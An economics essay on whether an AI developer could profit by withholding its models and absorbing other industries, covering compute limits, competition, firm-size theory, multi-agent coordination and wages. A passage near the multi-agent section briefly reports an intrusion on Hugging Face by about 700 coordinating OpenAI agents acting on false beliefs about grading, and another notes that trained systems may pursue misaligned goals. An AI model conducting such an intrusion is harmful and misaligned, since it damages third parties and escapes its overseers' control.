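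The prediction assumes that developers have enough computing power to serve everyone, which they don't at present. Huxiu's *AI大厂进入相互设防阶段* (2026), citing a Financial Times report, says that Google limited Meta's use of its Gemini models around March 2026 because it could not supply as much capacity as Meta wanted. Suppose two developers have identical models that would save buyers $40 a unit, and each can serve only 400,000 of the million units made each month. Buyers will outbid one another for the limited supply until access costs almost $40 a unit. Both developers then make a lot of money, even though neither has a better model. They may not keep it, because the owners of chips and data centres can raise prices when contracts come up for renewal.

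A shortage of computing power also makes entering a market less attractive, because the developer gives up more revenue from selling access for each chip it uses to run, say, its own hospital.

Developers can also protect their profits by offering models that differ from their competitors'. *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending*, from The Information, reports that Anthropic takes a hard line on discounts for large customers that have used up what they bought, while OpenAI is more flexible. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter account of the same report, says that these Anthropic customers have to negotiate a new contract or pay more, and that OpenAI is cutting its prices to catch up. If the two companies' models were interchangeable, Anthropic could not stay this strict for long. Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price*, argues that the model with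 the most expensive tokens can be the cheapest to use for a job. A model that charges twice as much per token but needs only a third as many would complete a job for two-thirds of the price.

Secrecy is a third possible defence, since developers that hide their methods may take longer to reach similar performance. The essay *Model access for third parties* predicts that public models will trail the best internal ones by three to six months. It suggests that if AI speeds up research more and more, the advantage this gap gives a developer's own staff could grow from a factor of two to a factor of 60. The evidence so far leaves it uncertain whether research will accelerate in this way. Secrecy protects profits only if rivals can't reach the same performance by another route.

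So far, competition has not removed the profits. In October 2026 Anthropic published its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public in the United States. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion and its adjusted operating margin at 11%. That is an operating profit of about $1.8 billion for the quarter, although adjusted figures usually leave out some real costs. Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion of it. A 10% annual return on the other $10 billion would be only $1 billion a year, so Anthropic appears to be earning an economic profit. But it isn't safe from competition. Its revenue growth slowed that quarter, which Mowshowitz attributes partly to customers' dislike of several of its models and the quality of OpenAI's.

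### How many developers are close to the lead

The value of withholding access to a system depends on how good the next-best one is, and in 2026 the next-best was very good. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) describes how OpenAI looked unstoppable until autumn 2025, when Google's Gemini models overtook it. By spring, Anthropic had passed OpenAI in revenue from businesses, and in April OpenAI's GPT-5.5 returned to the top of several important tests.

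By October, four companies had models at the frontier. *Patience on AI* (Patience, 2026) counts Muse Wonder as the first Meta model to join those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In July, Big Technology counted more loosely and found five, six or seven competitors, including Chinese open-weight models and SpaceX. Some of these companies care little about profiting from their models. Three days after releasing Muse Wonder, Meta gave away the weights of another model, Muse Spark Open.

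With this many competitors, a general refusal to sell would be hard to sustain. Suppose five developers had equally good systems and none sold access. The first to sell could charge up to $40 a unit in the example, because its customers could otherwise only work without AI. The others would then lose little by selling too. A developer might hesitate to pay for a sales operation if it expected a price war, but today's developers already have sales operations.

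Open-weight models make withholding even harder, because no developer can stop a firm from using one it has already downloaded. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures their lag in days by finding when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high as each open-weight model on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. On December 3, 2026, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, a level that Anthropic had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

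The lag depends on when someone measures it. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out in early November, and the lag then grew by a day every day. Over the past two and a half years, several of the main open-weight models have been between two and six months behind at launch. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) found in September that the best open model scored three points below the best closed one and cost 60% as much. The lag is longer in some fields, such as cybersecurity, where Barry calculates it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI.

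For many firms, a model that is a few months old is good enough. Mozilla found that open and closed models could both handle software tasks that take a person less than eight hours, and that closed models were better at longer ones. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the best open models can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so quickly. In the worked example, an open-weight model would be the alternative that lets an established firm produce for $70. It would therefore limit what the leader can charge even if hardly anyone used it. Patience makes the same point about the whole industry.

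These figures compare only models that the public can use. If the best internal models are three to six months ahead of the public ones, the leading open-weight model is six to nine months behind the best internal models. Withholding the best models could lengthen this lag, because rivals could not distill from them. Withholding would therefore slow some of the rivals that make it unattractive today, but it would have less effect on Google or Meta, which can make their own advances.

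### How developers treat their customers

The leading developers have so far continued to sell access while competing with some of the buyers. Anthropic had introduced 13 tools for particular industries by June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Vertical Software Rollout Threatens Enterprise AI Builders* (2026). The first was Claude Code, a programming tool, in February 2025, and the newest were for financial services, lawyers and small businesses. Anthropic used to warn customers before it released a product that might compete with theirs, but it no longer always does. In October it said it may compete with start-ups from "time to time" in "select categories", according to Tech.eu's *Anthropic says may compete with application layer startups from “time to time”* (2026).

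The best-known dispute concerns design software. The Decoder's *The AI industry's platform trap* describes how Anthropic invited Figma and Canva to be launch partners for Claude Design, then expanded the product shortly before release until it competed with theirs. Figma withdrew, and its chief executive said that Anthropic was "not consistently candid in their communications". Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, had already overtaken two older tools in revenue, Cursor and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot. Cursor's maker was also an Anthropic customer.

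Design and programming tools fit the worked example well. Anthropic's set-up costs were low because it already had many of the customers and a software company doesn't need operating theatres or a banking licence. Its success in these markets is therefore weak evidence about whether it could profitably open a hospital.

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, it also quietly reduced the model's performance for customers who were using it to build their own AI. After complaints, it agreed to tell them when this happened. Officially, the restriction was meant to stop foreign adversaries and rival developers from improving their technology, but The Decoder reports that some developers suspected Anthropic of saving its best technology for its own products.

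Customers can respond by buying elsewhere. Some now offer their own users a choice of several developers' models, PYMNTS reports, and others say they understand their industry's needs better than Anthropic does. Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, and Cursor have started to train their own models, according to 龙. These reactions make entry more expensive than the worked example suggests. Suppose a developer earns $10 million a year from selling access in each of 20 industries, then enters one of them and earns $15 million there instead. If its income from the other 19 falls by 3% because customers no longer trust it, it loses $5.7 million, which is more than the $5 million it gained by entering.

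Developers have been quicker to refuse one another access. In June 2025, Anthropic withdrew most access to Claude from Windsurf, another programming tool, after reports that OpenAI planned to buy it. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan cited limited computing power, but also said "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*.

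In 2026, after SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI decided to end the tool's access to its models on November 12, citing earlier breaches of contract (Tunguz 2026, *The Great Segmentation*). Anthropic responded by promising more computing power for Claude inside Cursor (The State of AI, *Industry & Platforms*). This fits the theory's prediction that when several developers have good models, one developer's refusal to sell gives another an opportunity to sell.

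In the clearest cases of companies withholding AI models in 2026, the official reason was something other than profit. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview in April, and in June the US government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at first, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The AI Industry as You Know It Died Today*. The government was concerned that criminals would use the models, for example to break into computer systems. Such limits can be temporary, and by December anyone could buy access to the newer Claude Fable 5.2.

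Limits imposed for safety can also give a developer a commercial advantage. Info-Tech's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026) reports that in August, Anthropic refused to release Mythos 5 for general use and let businesses use it only inside Anthropic's own code-scanning service. A competing security company could buy the service but could not build a better one on the same model. Developers also don't have to weaken the models they use in their own products.

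Refusing to sell for openly commercial reasons would be riskier. 龙 expects that Anthropic, as the largest seller of access to AI models, would face a major antitrust investigation if it kept its best technology from competitors. Microsoft and Google both lost monopoly cases after favouring their own products. A developer that could cite a real danger would have a better defence, and regulators would struggle to tell how much of its motive was safety and how much was profit.

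## What limits the size of a single firm

A developer that used its best system to compete would have to run many kinds of business at once. *The Last Company* describes a single organisation that would own the hospital, the laboratories and the bank. The argument's third premise is that such an organisation could keep growing without the limits that ordinary firms face.

### Why one firm does not make everything

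In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why one big firm doesn't carry out all production. Frank Knight had written in 1933 that the possibility of monopoly gain offers "a powerful incentive to continuous and unlimited expansion". Economists usually answer that a firm gets harder to coordinate as it grows, an idea that *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) traces to Coase and his contemporary Austin Robinson.

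Using a market is costly too. Suppose a bakery chain spends $20,000 a year finding flour suppliers, negotiating with them and checking their deliveries. Running its own mill would take up $50,000 worth of its managers' time, so if the flour itself costs the same either way, the chain should buy it. If AI managers cut the $50,000 to $5,000, the chain should build the mill. But if AI also cuts the $20,000 to $2,000 by finding suppliers and drafting contracts, the chain should keep buying flour. Better AI makes firms larger only where it makes running an activity cheaper than dealing with a supplier.

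Friedrich Hayek made a related argument about whole economies in 1945, in reply to economists who thought that a planning board with enough information could set prices and production targets efficiently. He argued that no single mind could ever have that information, because so much of it is "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". A haulier knows which lorries will travel half empty tomorrow, and a shopkeeper knows which customers will accept a substitute. Much of this would be out of date or garbled by the time it reached a planner. The headquarters of a very large firm has the same problem, since it has to plan for everything the firm owns.

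Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, think AI weakens Hayek's argument. It can record and pass on knowledge that people used to carry in their heads, and one AI system can take in far more information than one person. In their model, a headquarters and N local managers decide who should own the firm's sites. The number λ (lambda) is how many times more a manager's effort is worth when headquarters runs the sites together, and α (alpha) is the share of that effort's ordinary value that the manager could produce alone. Headquarters can keep track of only K sites. Central ownership is sure to be better if:

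λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N+1)/(N−1))

In an example with 100 sites and an α of 0.2, headquarters can keep track of only ten sites. Central ownership is then sure to win only if running the sites together makes effort more than 12 times as valuable. If AI lets headquarters keep track of all 100, the threshold falls to 1.2 times.

This assumes that local knowledge can be passed to headquarters. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find that if it can't, local managers should own their sites. For example, a café manager has more reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes if she owns the ovens, because she could still use that knowledge if she fell out with the franchise.

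Computers have already moved some decisions from shops to headquarters. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and managers there decided what each store would stock. Between 1977 and 2007, the share of American retail sales and jobs in single-shop businesses fell from about half to about a third. These cases are only weak evidence about AI, since large chains have other advantages, such as cheaper bulk buying. Walmart also used its data to deal more closely with manufacturers, and it became an enormous retailer while still buying most of what it sold from other firms.

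A much more powerful system might eliminate firms. Chatterji and colleagues exclude an all-knowing AI planner from their analysis because it might solve Hayek's problem without markets. But they add that dividing scarce resources among many people with different wants is a very hard computation, even for an advanced AI.

### Human limits and limits that AI might share

Large organisations are hard to run partly because they are made up of people. People can attend to very little at once. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite an estimate that deliberate thought handles as little as 60 bits a second. People also have tacit knowledge, meaning things they know but can't put into words. Chatterji and colleagues retell the story of a Matsushita team that was trying to build a bread-making machine in 1985. The engineers compared X-rays of machine-kneaded and hand-kneaded loaves but learned nothing useful.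 A software developer, Ikuko Tanaka, had to spend months as a hotel baker's apprentice before the team could reproduce the baker's way of stretching and twisting the dough. Employees may also want things that conflict with the firm's interests, such as a promotion or an easy day, so the firm has to pay for supervision.

Copies of an AI model might avoid all three problems. One copy can pass its full working notes to another, and copying the model's files also copies its tacit skills. A developer can try to train every copy to pursue the same goal. Hadfield and Koh say that the obstacles to unlimited growth seem intrinsic to people but not to AI.

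Ide and Talamàs (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, study how experts' time limits the size of a firm. In their model, less knowledgeable people do routine work and pass the problems they can't solve to more knowledgeable ones. Suppose each worker has two problems a week that they can't solve, and each takes an expert half an hour. An expert working 40 hours a week can support 40 workers, so a firm with 400 workers has to find ten experts. If an AI system has the same knowledge as the experts, the firm can run as many copies of it as it has computing power for.

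Ide and Talamàs assume that every firm can use the same AI, so in their model removing this bottleneck does not favour any one firm. If the AI can do projects by itself, the most knowledgeable people benefit most, because they can hand their routine work to it. If it can only give advice, the least knowledgeable people benefit most, but total output is lower.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect two limits on central control to remain even in an economy run entirely by AI. Signals take time to travel, so a trading program or a drone may have to act before a distant headquarters can reply. And no set of instructions covers every event, so whoever is on the spot needs some authority to improvise. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add that current AI systems handle rare cases badly because they have seen few examples, though this may improve.

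Conflicting interests could also return, this time between the firm and its AI systems. Hadfield and Koh point out that developers can't be sure what goal a trained system is pursuing. If that goal were slightly wrong, a million copies of the system would all share a goal that differed from the firm's.

Copies of one AI system also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a chain has 1,000 branches, and each human manager has a 1% chance per year of making a mistake that ruins the branch. The chain should expect to lose about ten branches a year, which it can survive. If copies of one AI system run all the branches and share a blind spot, the average loss may still be ten a year, but it could come as a 1% chance of losing all 1,000 at once, a risk that lenders and insurers would take into account.

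Some work also can't all be done at once. Ten thousand AI chemists can't all use one reactor at the same time, and many experiments depend on the result of the one before. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* applies this point to research in general, and argues that forecasts should consider both how much research effort is available and how much of it people or machines can usefully apply at one time.

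### A model of competence and coordination

Alex Imas, Andrew Koh and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind give the most detailed account of how AI could change the size of firms. In *Organizing Intelligence*, published in October 2026, they distinguish competence, which is how good a firm's members are at their tasks, from coordination, which is how well they work together as the firm grows.

In their main example, the output per member of a firm with m members is:

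L × e^(1.75m/(1+m)) × (1+m)^y × 1/(1+m)

L is competence, and y is the members' average score for coordination. The exponential term is the gain from dividing work more finely, which is large at first and then levels off. The term with y is the benefit of building on colleagues' work, and the last term is the cost of splitting one's attention among them. When y is below 1, output per member rises with size and then falls. One more member adds 1.75/(1+m)² in proportional terms through the division of work and takes away (1−y)/(1+m) through worse coordination. The two are equal at the best size:

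m* = 1.75/(1−y) − 1

The best size is 6 members if y is 0.75, the figure for the model's human specialists, 16.5 if y is 0.9 (the model allows fractions of a member), and 174 if y is 0.99. Once y reaches 1 there is no best size, and above 1 output per member grows without limit. A small improvement in coordination can therefore have a very large effect if AI's y is already close to 1.

The formula for the best size does not include competence. Making every member twice as skilled doubles the firm's output, but it doesn't make a larger firm any more efficient than a smaller one. The number 1.75 is illustrative, and Imas, Koh and Legg admit that the formula is somewhat ad hoc. With 0.5 in place of 1.75, the best size at y = 0.99 would be 49 instead of 174, but the limit would still disappear at y = 1.

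Output per member falls only slightly at first as a firm grows past its best size. Programmers in a firm of six, the best size, produce 5.0 units each, and those in a firm of twelve produce 4.8. By the same formula, a firm of 600 would produce about 2.1 units per member, or 42% as much as a firm of six. A developer whose AI was three times as competent as its rivals' workers could therefore run a firm a hundred times too large and still produce more per member than they do. In the model, this advantage can't last, because rivals can rent the same AI and use it in firms closer to the best size.

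The example economy has six programmers, six writers and two coordinators. Programmers score 9 for programming and 1 for writing, and writers have the reverse scores. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its average skills, which weights the weaker skill heavily. A firm of programmers alone scores 1.8, but one with equal numbers of programmers and writers scores 5. An AI that scored 4 at both tasks would outperform every person working alone but not a mixed team that coordinated equally well. Tests that compare an AI with individual people can therefore overstate how ready it is to displace firms.

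### Four kinds of AI and two ways to displace people

AI now enters as copies that any firm can rent for 1 unit each. Firms can sell in a large market, where buyers take any amount at the same price, or in a small one, where the price falls to zero once output reaches 200 units. Imas, Koh and Legg compare four kinds of AI:

| Kind of AI | Task skills | Coordination | AI firms | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
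| Minimal AGI | About the human average | About the human average | About 7 copies each | All employed, at lower wages |
| Supercompetent | Better than everyone | Still about the human average | About 7 copies each | Specialists serve the small market and coordinators work with AI |
| Supercooperative | Not better than the best people at every task | Above 1 | One giant firm in the large market | Specialists keep their jobs and some coordinators lose theirs |
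| Superintelligent | Better than everyone | Above 1 | One giant firm in the large market | Specialists work in the small market and coordinators lose their jobs |

Minimal AGI cuts specialists' wages from 4.15 to 2.90 without putting anyone out of work, because it raises output and lowers prices. With supercompetent AI, coordinators earn more than specialists (0.48 against 0.39) because they make the AI copies around them more productive, even though they are the worst at both tasks.

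A giant firm appears only when y, the measure of coordination, exceeds 1. If y is 1.1, a very large firm can double its output with only 88% more AI copies, which lowers its cost per unit by about 6%. Two equal firms would spend about 6.5% more to produce the same output, so in a large enough market one firm ends up with nearly all the sales. If coordination keeps improving, the giant firm shrinks again, but it has no more competitors than before.

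The giant firm cannot use its advantage in a small market. People with specialist skills still find work there, even alongside superintelligent AI, because of comparative advantage. Imas, Koh and Legg claim this only for AI around the threshold of superintelligence and do not say what would happen if AI kept improving.

They also give two examples of how people could lose their jobs, one slow and one sudden. In both, people can earn 1 unit outside these industries, which is also what an AI copy costs. In the slow case, people and AI work in the same firm. The AI's coordination stays at 0.96 while its task skills rise from 3 to 3.4, and the firm gradually cuts the number of human specialists from 4.58 to zero. In the sudden case, people and AI work in separate firms. The AI's task skills stay at 4 while its coordination rises from 0.80 to 1.04. When coordination reaches about 0.85, AI-only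 firms become cheaper than human-only firms, and the number of human specialists with jobs falls from 12 to zero.

In the sudden case, many small AI firms would replace the existing human ones. At a coordination score of 0.85, the best AI firm has only about 11 copies of the AI. One developer would own all of these firms only if nobody else could get the AI.

### The assumptions that produce the giant firm

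Imas, Koh and Legg stress that these results follow from assumptions and are not forecasts. They think regulation, competition between AI providers, limited capacity and rigid supply contracts would probably prevent a single firm from taking over in practice.

The model's most important assumption is competitive entry. Every active firm breaks even, and an outsider can offer to replace the whole industry if everyone would be at least as well off. The giant firm therefore makes no economic profit. If it raised its price, another firm would rent the same AI and replace it. So the model explains how an AI organisation could grow very large, but not how its owner would get rich. *The Last Company* assumes instead that one developer has the AI and nobody else can rent it.

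The earlier example also assumes that the price of computing power stays fixed however much firms use. Suppose instead that when the firm doubles its output, its extra demand for chips raises the rent on every copy by 10%. Its cost per unit then rises by 3% instead of falling by 6%. The higher rent would limit how cheaply the firm could produce and how many industries it could enter. It would not necessarily break up the firm, because smaller rivals would pay the same rent and need more copies per unit of output.

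Firms in the model can also run unlimited copies of an AI system, but a real developer would be limited by its chips. If it had enough chips for a million copies, it could not run three industries that each needed 500,000, however well its agents worked together. It would have to choose among them or leave part of the work to others.

Finally, this assumes that each copy's coordination score stays the same as the firm grows. Seven copies that share a task may coordinate very well because each can read everything the others write, but seven million copies could not do that. If the score fell from 1.05 to 0.99 as the firm grew, the firm's size would be limited again. So how well AI coordinates in very large teams matters too, and researchers have barely begun to measure it.

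### How well AI agents work together now

The available measurements put AI teams well below the threshold. *Organizing Intelligence* cites an estimate from Toby Ord's *Swarm Scaling* (2026) that a team's output rises with the number of agents to the power of 0.48 to 0.68. At that rate, a team with 100 times as many agents would produce only 9 to 23 times as much, while a firm above the threshold would produce more than 100 times as much. The estimate leaves out speed, which is a large part of the value of using many agents. It also doesn't show that AI coordinates worse than people, because the model's figure of 0.75 for human specialists is an assumption.

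The best controlled experiment gives a more mixed picture. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web browsing and software engineering. They tested 260 set-ups and gave teams and single agents the same total computing budget. The results depended heavily on the task:

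- On financial analysis, which agents can divide into separate parts, a team with a central coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent.
- On web browsing, agents that communicated directly with one another did 9.2% better.
- On planning tasks where each step depends on the last, every kind of team did worse, by 39% to 70%.

*Organizing Intelligence* cites the losses on planning but leaves out the gains, which matter because a developer could use teams of agents for the work that suits them and single agents for the rest.

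Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to make results worse once a single agent could already do more than 45% of a task set. Teams may therefore add less as models improve. Extra agents can make results worse partly because a team with a fixed budget uses some of it on messages, which leaves each agent less for its own work. A developer who needs an answer quickly might still pay more to get it sooner.

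Messages between agents also lose information. Copies of a model start out the same, but they see different things as they work. Kim and colleagues cite a finding that agents' views of a situation overlapped by only 34% after ten interactions. One copy could in theory pass another everything it has seen, but reading it all would use up the time and computing power that the team was meant to save, so agents send summaries, as people do.

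The way agents are organised strongly affects how much their errors grow. When agents worked separately and nobody checked their results, errors grew 17.2-fold on their way to the final answer, compared with 4.4-fold when there was a central coordinator. Firms use editors, auditors and quality inspectors to solve similar problems, and AI firms might need equivalents.

Other studies find similar weaknesses. Mert Cemri and colleagues examined 1,642 records of AI teams at work for *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025) and sorted the failures into 14 types. According to *ToMAS* (2026), a paper on how well agents keep track of what others know, most of the failures came from unclear specifications and poor coordination, not from weak models. *Organizing Intelligence* puts the failure rate in these tests at 41% to 87% of tasks. That rate doesn't show how many tasks a single agent would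 have completed, but *ToMAS* reports that simpler systems generally beat teams on the same budget.

Some of the failures resemble those of human committees. In case studies from *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents estimated the probability of various events. In one case, they criticised one another's estimates until a correct minority view disappeared. In another, agents working in sequence produced a confident estimate without checking that the earlier agents had found any real evidence.

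Cemri and colleagues, quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), conclude that better models alone will not fix all these failures, because a badly designed organisation can fail even when its members are very capable. This supports treating competence and coordination as separate abilities. Coordination could still improve quickly, since AI systems could also learn to design better organisations.

Many of these experiments used models from 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. But Kim and colleagues found that the newer models they tested did best with the same kinds of team. Comments by OpenAI researcher Noam Brown also suggest that the problem remains. In a September 2026 interview cited in *Organizing Intelligence*, he credited coordination between agents with less than 10% of recent breakthroughs, and single agents working for a long time with the rest. When OpenAI trains agents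 together, they easily fall into working separately instead of dividing up the job.

The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face in July is a reason not to be too confident about these limits. The agents exchanged 70,000 messages, many based on false beliefs about how OpenAI would grade them, and about 700 agents took part in the intrusion. Although this was a failure of control, few people would have predicted coordination on that scale from the laboratory results.

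Data on companies fit the view that AI has so far made firms smaller. *Organizing Intelligence* cites evidence that start-ups built around AI employ 25% fewer people than similar start-ups and have proportionally fewer managers. These figures leave out AI agents. Firm size is usually measured by the number of employees, which makes a start-up with 15 employees and 500 agents a small firm, so Imas, Koh and Legg want statisticians to count agents too.

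### Why large companies often lose to small ones

Size and money were not enough to keep Google consistently ahead in the AI industry. Its researchers invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and it had its own chips and data centres and an enormous number of users. OpenAI, a much smaller company, still pulled ahead, and Google's lead in autumn 2025 was brief.

In large companies, managers protect products that already make money, and approval for a new one can take months. Employees of a start-up often own shares and know that a failed product could end the company, while employees of a large firm can do well without taking risks. These are problems of coordination and conflicting interests, so hiring smarter people doesn't solve them.

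AI agents could remove some of these handicaps. A large software company can't afford to have its engineers study every start-up and build a competing version of each successful product. With cheap agents it could, and it already has customers to sell those versions to. Agents also don't compete for promotion unless someone trains them to. But people still choose what a company should work on, and if its leaders choose badly, even excellent agents could end up building the wrong product.

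According to Chatterji and colleagues, start-ups benefit from having no old procedures to replace, while large firms benefit from better access to computing power and closer relationships with AI developers. If AI made large organisations work much better, many of the winners would be existing large companies, such as hospital chains, retailers and banks. A hospital chain, for example, would gain more than an AI developer that had never run a hospital, provided the developer sold it the AI.

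### Large firms and market power

Besides better coordination, a firm might also grow because the data it collects improves its AI agents. Hadfield and Koh describe a feedback loop in which the agents produce data as they work, the firm uses the data to improve them, and every copy gets the improvement. A lesson learned in one AI-run branch could reach a thousand others the same day, whereas a human trainee's experience helps mainly that trainee. The firm with the most branches would then improve fastest.

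Agents might also carry skills from one industry to another. A system that schedules operating theatres well might need little extra training to schedule aircraft repairs. Hadfield and Koh discuss a model in which firms can merge to combine their abilities or split to separate them. In the model, as it gets cheaper to keep different abilities in one firm and different markets come to need similar abilities, a few firms that operate across many industries suddenly replace many specialised ones.

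But they warn that a large firm need not have market power, the ability to keep its price above its costs without losing its customers. Suppose a giant AI firm makes a product for $10 a unit. If a competitor could rent the same AI and immediately replace the giant at the same scale, the giant could charge only $10 and would make no economic profit. If new competitors had to start small, at a cost of $13 a unit, the giant could charge almost $13. If the developer withheld its AI and other firms' costs were $30 a unit, the giant could charge almost $30. The firm might be about the same size in all three cases, but its profit would range from nothing to nearly $20 a unit. A small firm, such as the only licensed pharmacy in a remote town, can also have market power.

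A developer could also take over an industry without building a giant firm. The best size in the model applies to agents working together as one organisation, but one owner can have many organisations. If AI worked best in groups of seven, a developer could own 10,000 such groups, give each its own customers, close the ones that lost money and copy the ones that did well. The developer would need to know little more than each group's profits. Antitrust authorities might object, but poor coordination would not prevent the takeover. Limits on the size of an organisation therefore protect other businesses only if those businesses can get AI nearly as good as the developer's, or own something the developer's groups would need.

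## Comparative advantage and what it protects

The argument's fourth premise is that other firms own nothing the developer needs for long. A common reply is the principle of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo set out in 1817. It holds that two sides can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. The principle gives people some reason to expect work even if AI is very capable, but it is a much weaker defence of businesses.

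### How both sides gain

Suppose a developer owns one AI system with its own robots. In an hour, the system can produce 30 designs or cook 6 meals, while a person can produce 1 design or cook 3 meals. The system is better at both tasks, but it gives up 5 designs for every meal it cooks, while the person gives up only a third of a design per meal. A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if it gives up less of other goods to make it than other producers do. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in cooking, and the system has one in design.

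Both work eight hours a day. Without trade, each spends half the day on each task. With trade, the person cooks all day and exchanges 12 meals for 24 of the developer's designs, so the system has to cook for only two hours instead of four:

| | Without trade | With trade |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | 120 designs and 24 meals | 156 designs and 24 meals |
| Person | 4 designs and 12 meals | 24 designs and 12 meals |

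The gains don't disappear when AI systems outnumber people. With thousands of systems, the few people can't cook enough for everyone, so some systems have to cook as well. Restrepo (2025) points out in *We Won’t be Missed* that when one side is much larger, it can make both goods, and the amount of one good it gives up to make the other then sets the rate at which they trade. A meal is now worth 5 designs, and an hour of human cooking trades for 15 designs instead of 6.

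But the person's pay can also fall, because the principle guarantees only that trading is at least as good as not trading. If better robots let each system cook 60 meals an hour while its design work stays the same, a meal is worth only half a design. An hour of the person's cooking then buys 1.5 designs. That is 90% less than before, but still more than the one design the person could produce alone.

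Comparative advantage lets people earn a living only if AI capacity is limited, trade costs little, and wages are enough to live on.

### The cost of replacing an hour of work

Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* treats computing power as the limit most likely to protect human jobs. In its example, an hour-long appointment with an AI doctor is worth $1,000 and one with a human doctor $200. But the computing power behind the AI doctor could earn $2,000 doing electrical engineering, so the human should see the patient. This argument holds only while computing power is scarce. If someone can supply more for a few dollars, AI will do both jobs.

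The cost of extra computing power caps wages. Before the better robots arrived, an hour of human cooking saved the AI system half an hour. If anyone can rent another such system for $1 an hour, including robots and electricity, no employer will pay a person more than 50 cents for an hour of cooking, or $4 for an eight-hour day.

How much a day's pay of $4 buys depends on the price of the things AI can't make cheap. The system's cooking costs about 17 cents a meal. If the ingredients cost another $2, a day's pay buys fewer than two meals, but if they cost 10 cents, it buys about 15. AI could save labour on farms, but farms would still need land, water and energy, which data centres use too.

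Noahpinion argues that the argument holds even if computing power is cheap, because as AI makes society richer, people demand more of it, which raises the value of its best uses. That could be true for years. If other customers would pay $80 an hour for the system, the cook could earn up to $40. But a system that costs $1 an hour to provide and rents for $80 is very profitable, so investors will build more of them until the rent falls, and wages will stay high only as long as something slows the building.

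For now, computing power is still scarce. In a June 2026 interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel noted that an H100, a widely used AI chip, cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, even though much better chips had come out since. He explained that smarter models make computing power more valuable. Chip factories are also getting more expensive, and their cost doubles every four years, according to a rule of thumb that Noahpinion cites. Noahpinion also calls for laws that limit data centres, so that AI never takes too much of the land and energy people need.

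### The comparison with horses

Horses also had a comparative advantage, but their role was "first diminished and then eliminated", according to the economist Wassily Leontief. He predicted the same for human labour in a line that Fortune (2026) quoted in January.

Horses had survived earlier machines. The essay *Learning (more) from horse employment history* says the railway cut the number of daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester from 29 to one by 1833. But trains created a lot of work carrying people and goods to and from stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. Tractors and motor vehicles were different because they eventually did nearly everything horses did. Economic Forces' *You are not a horse* (2026) puts the American horse population at 27.3 million in 1920. By 1960, about 3 million horses and mules remained on farms.

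The horse essay shows why comparative advantage didn't help horses. Suppose a horse can plough 1 acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles, and a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The horse has a comparative advantage in ploughing, and each acre it ploughs frees the tractor to haul another 10 ton-miles. If hauling earns 10 cents a ton-mile, the horse adds $1 a day. A farmer who pays $1.20 a day to keep the horse will get rid of it. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, which slowed the decline in horses but didn't stop it, probably because stables, vets and the farmer's own time stayed expensive.

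Economic Forces replies that horses basically had one job, whereas people can move to whatever consumers spend their savings on. Demand for human labour would reach zero only if no dollar spent anywhere paid for human work at any point in the supply chain. Suppose AI takes over 85% of the economy, and human labour makes up at least 30% of the value of the remaining 15%. Workers would still receive at least 4.5% of all income.

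This shows that some demand for human labor could survive, as some demand for horses did. Workers now receive roughly 60% of income. If their share fell to 4.5%, the economy would have to be about 13 times as large for them to earn the same total as before. The 15% and 30% used to calculate that share are assumptions.

People have protections that horses lacked. They can learn new trades, and they own homes, shares and land, so they wouldn't necessarily starve if wages fell too low to live on. They can also vote for governments that tax AI or limit its energy use. But these are reasons to expect people to be all right even if comparative advantage doesn't protect their wages.

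### Two models of wages

The price of land and energy also explains much of the disagreement between economic models. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* uses a standard equation for total output:

Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c

L is labour, including AI that can replace any worker. K is capital such as factories and roads, W is land, and A is the level of technology. The exponents add up to 1, and the wage is what one more worker adds to output.

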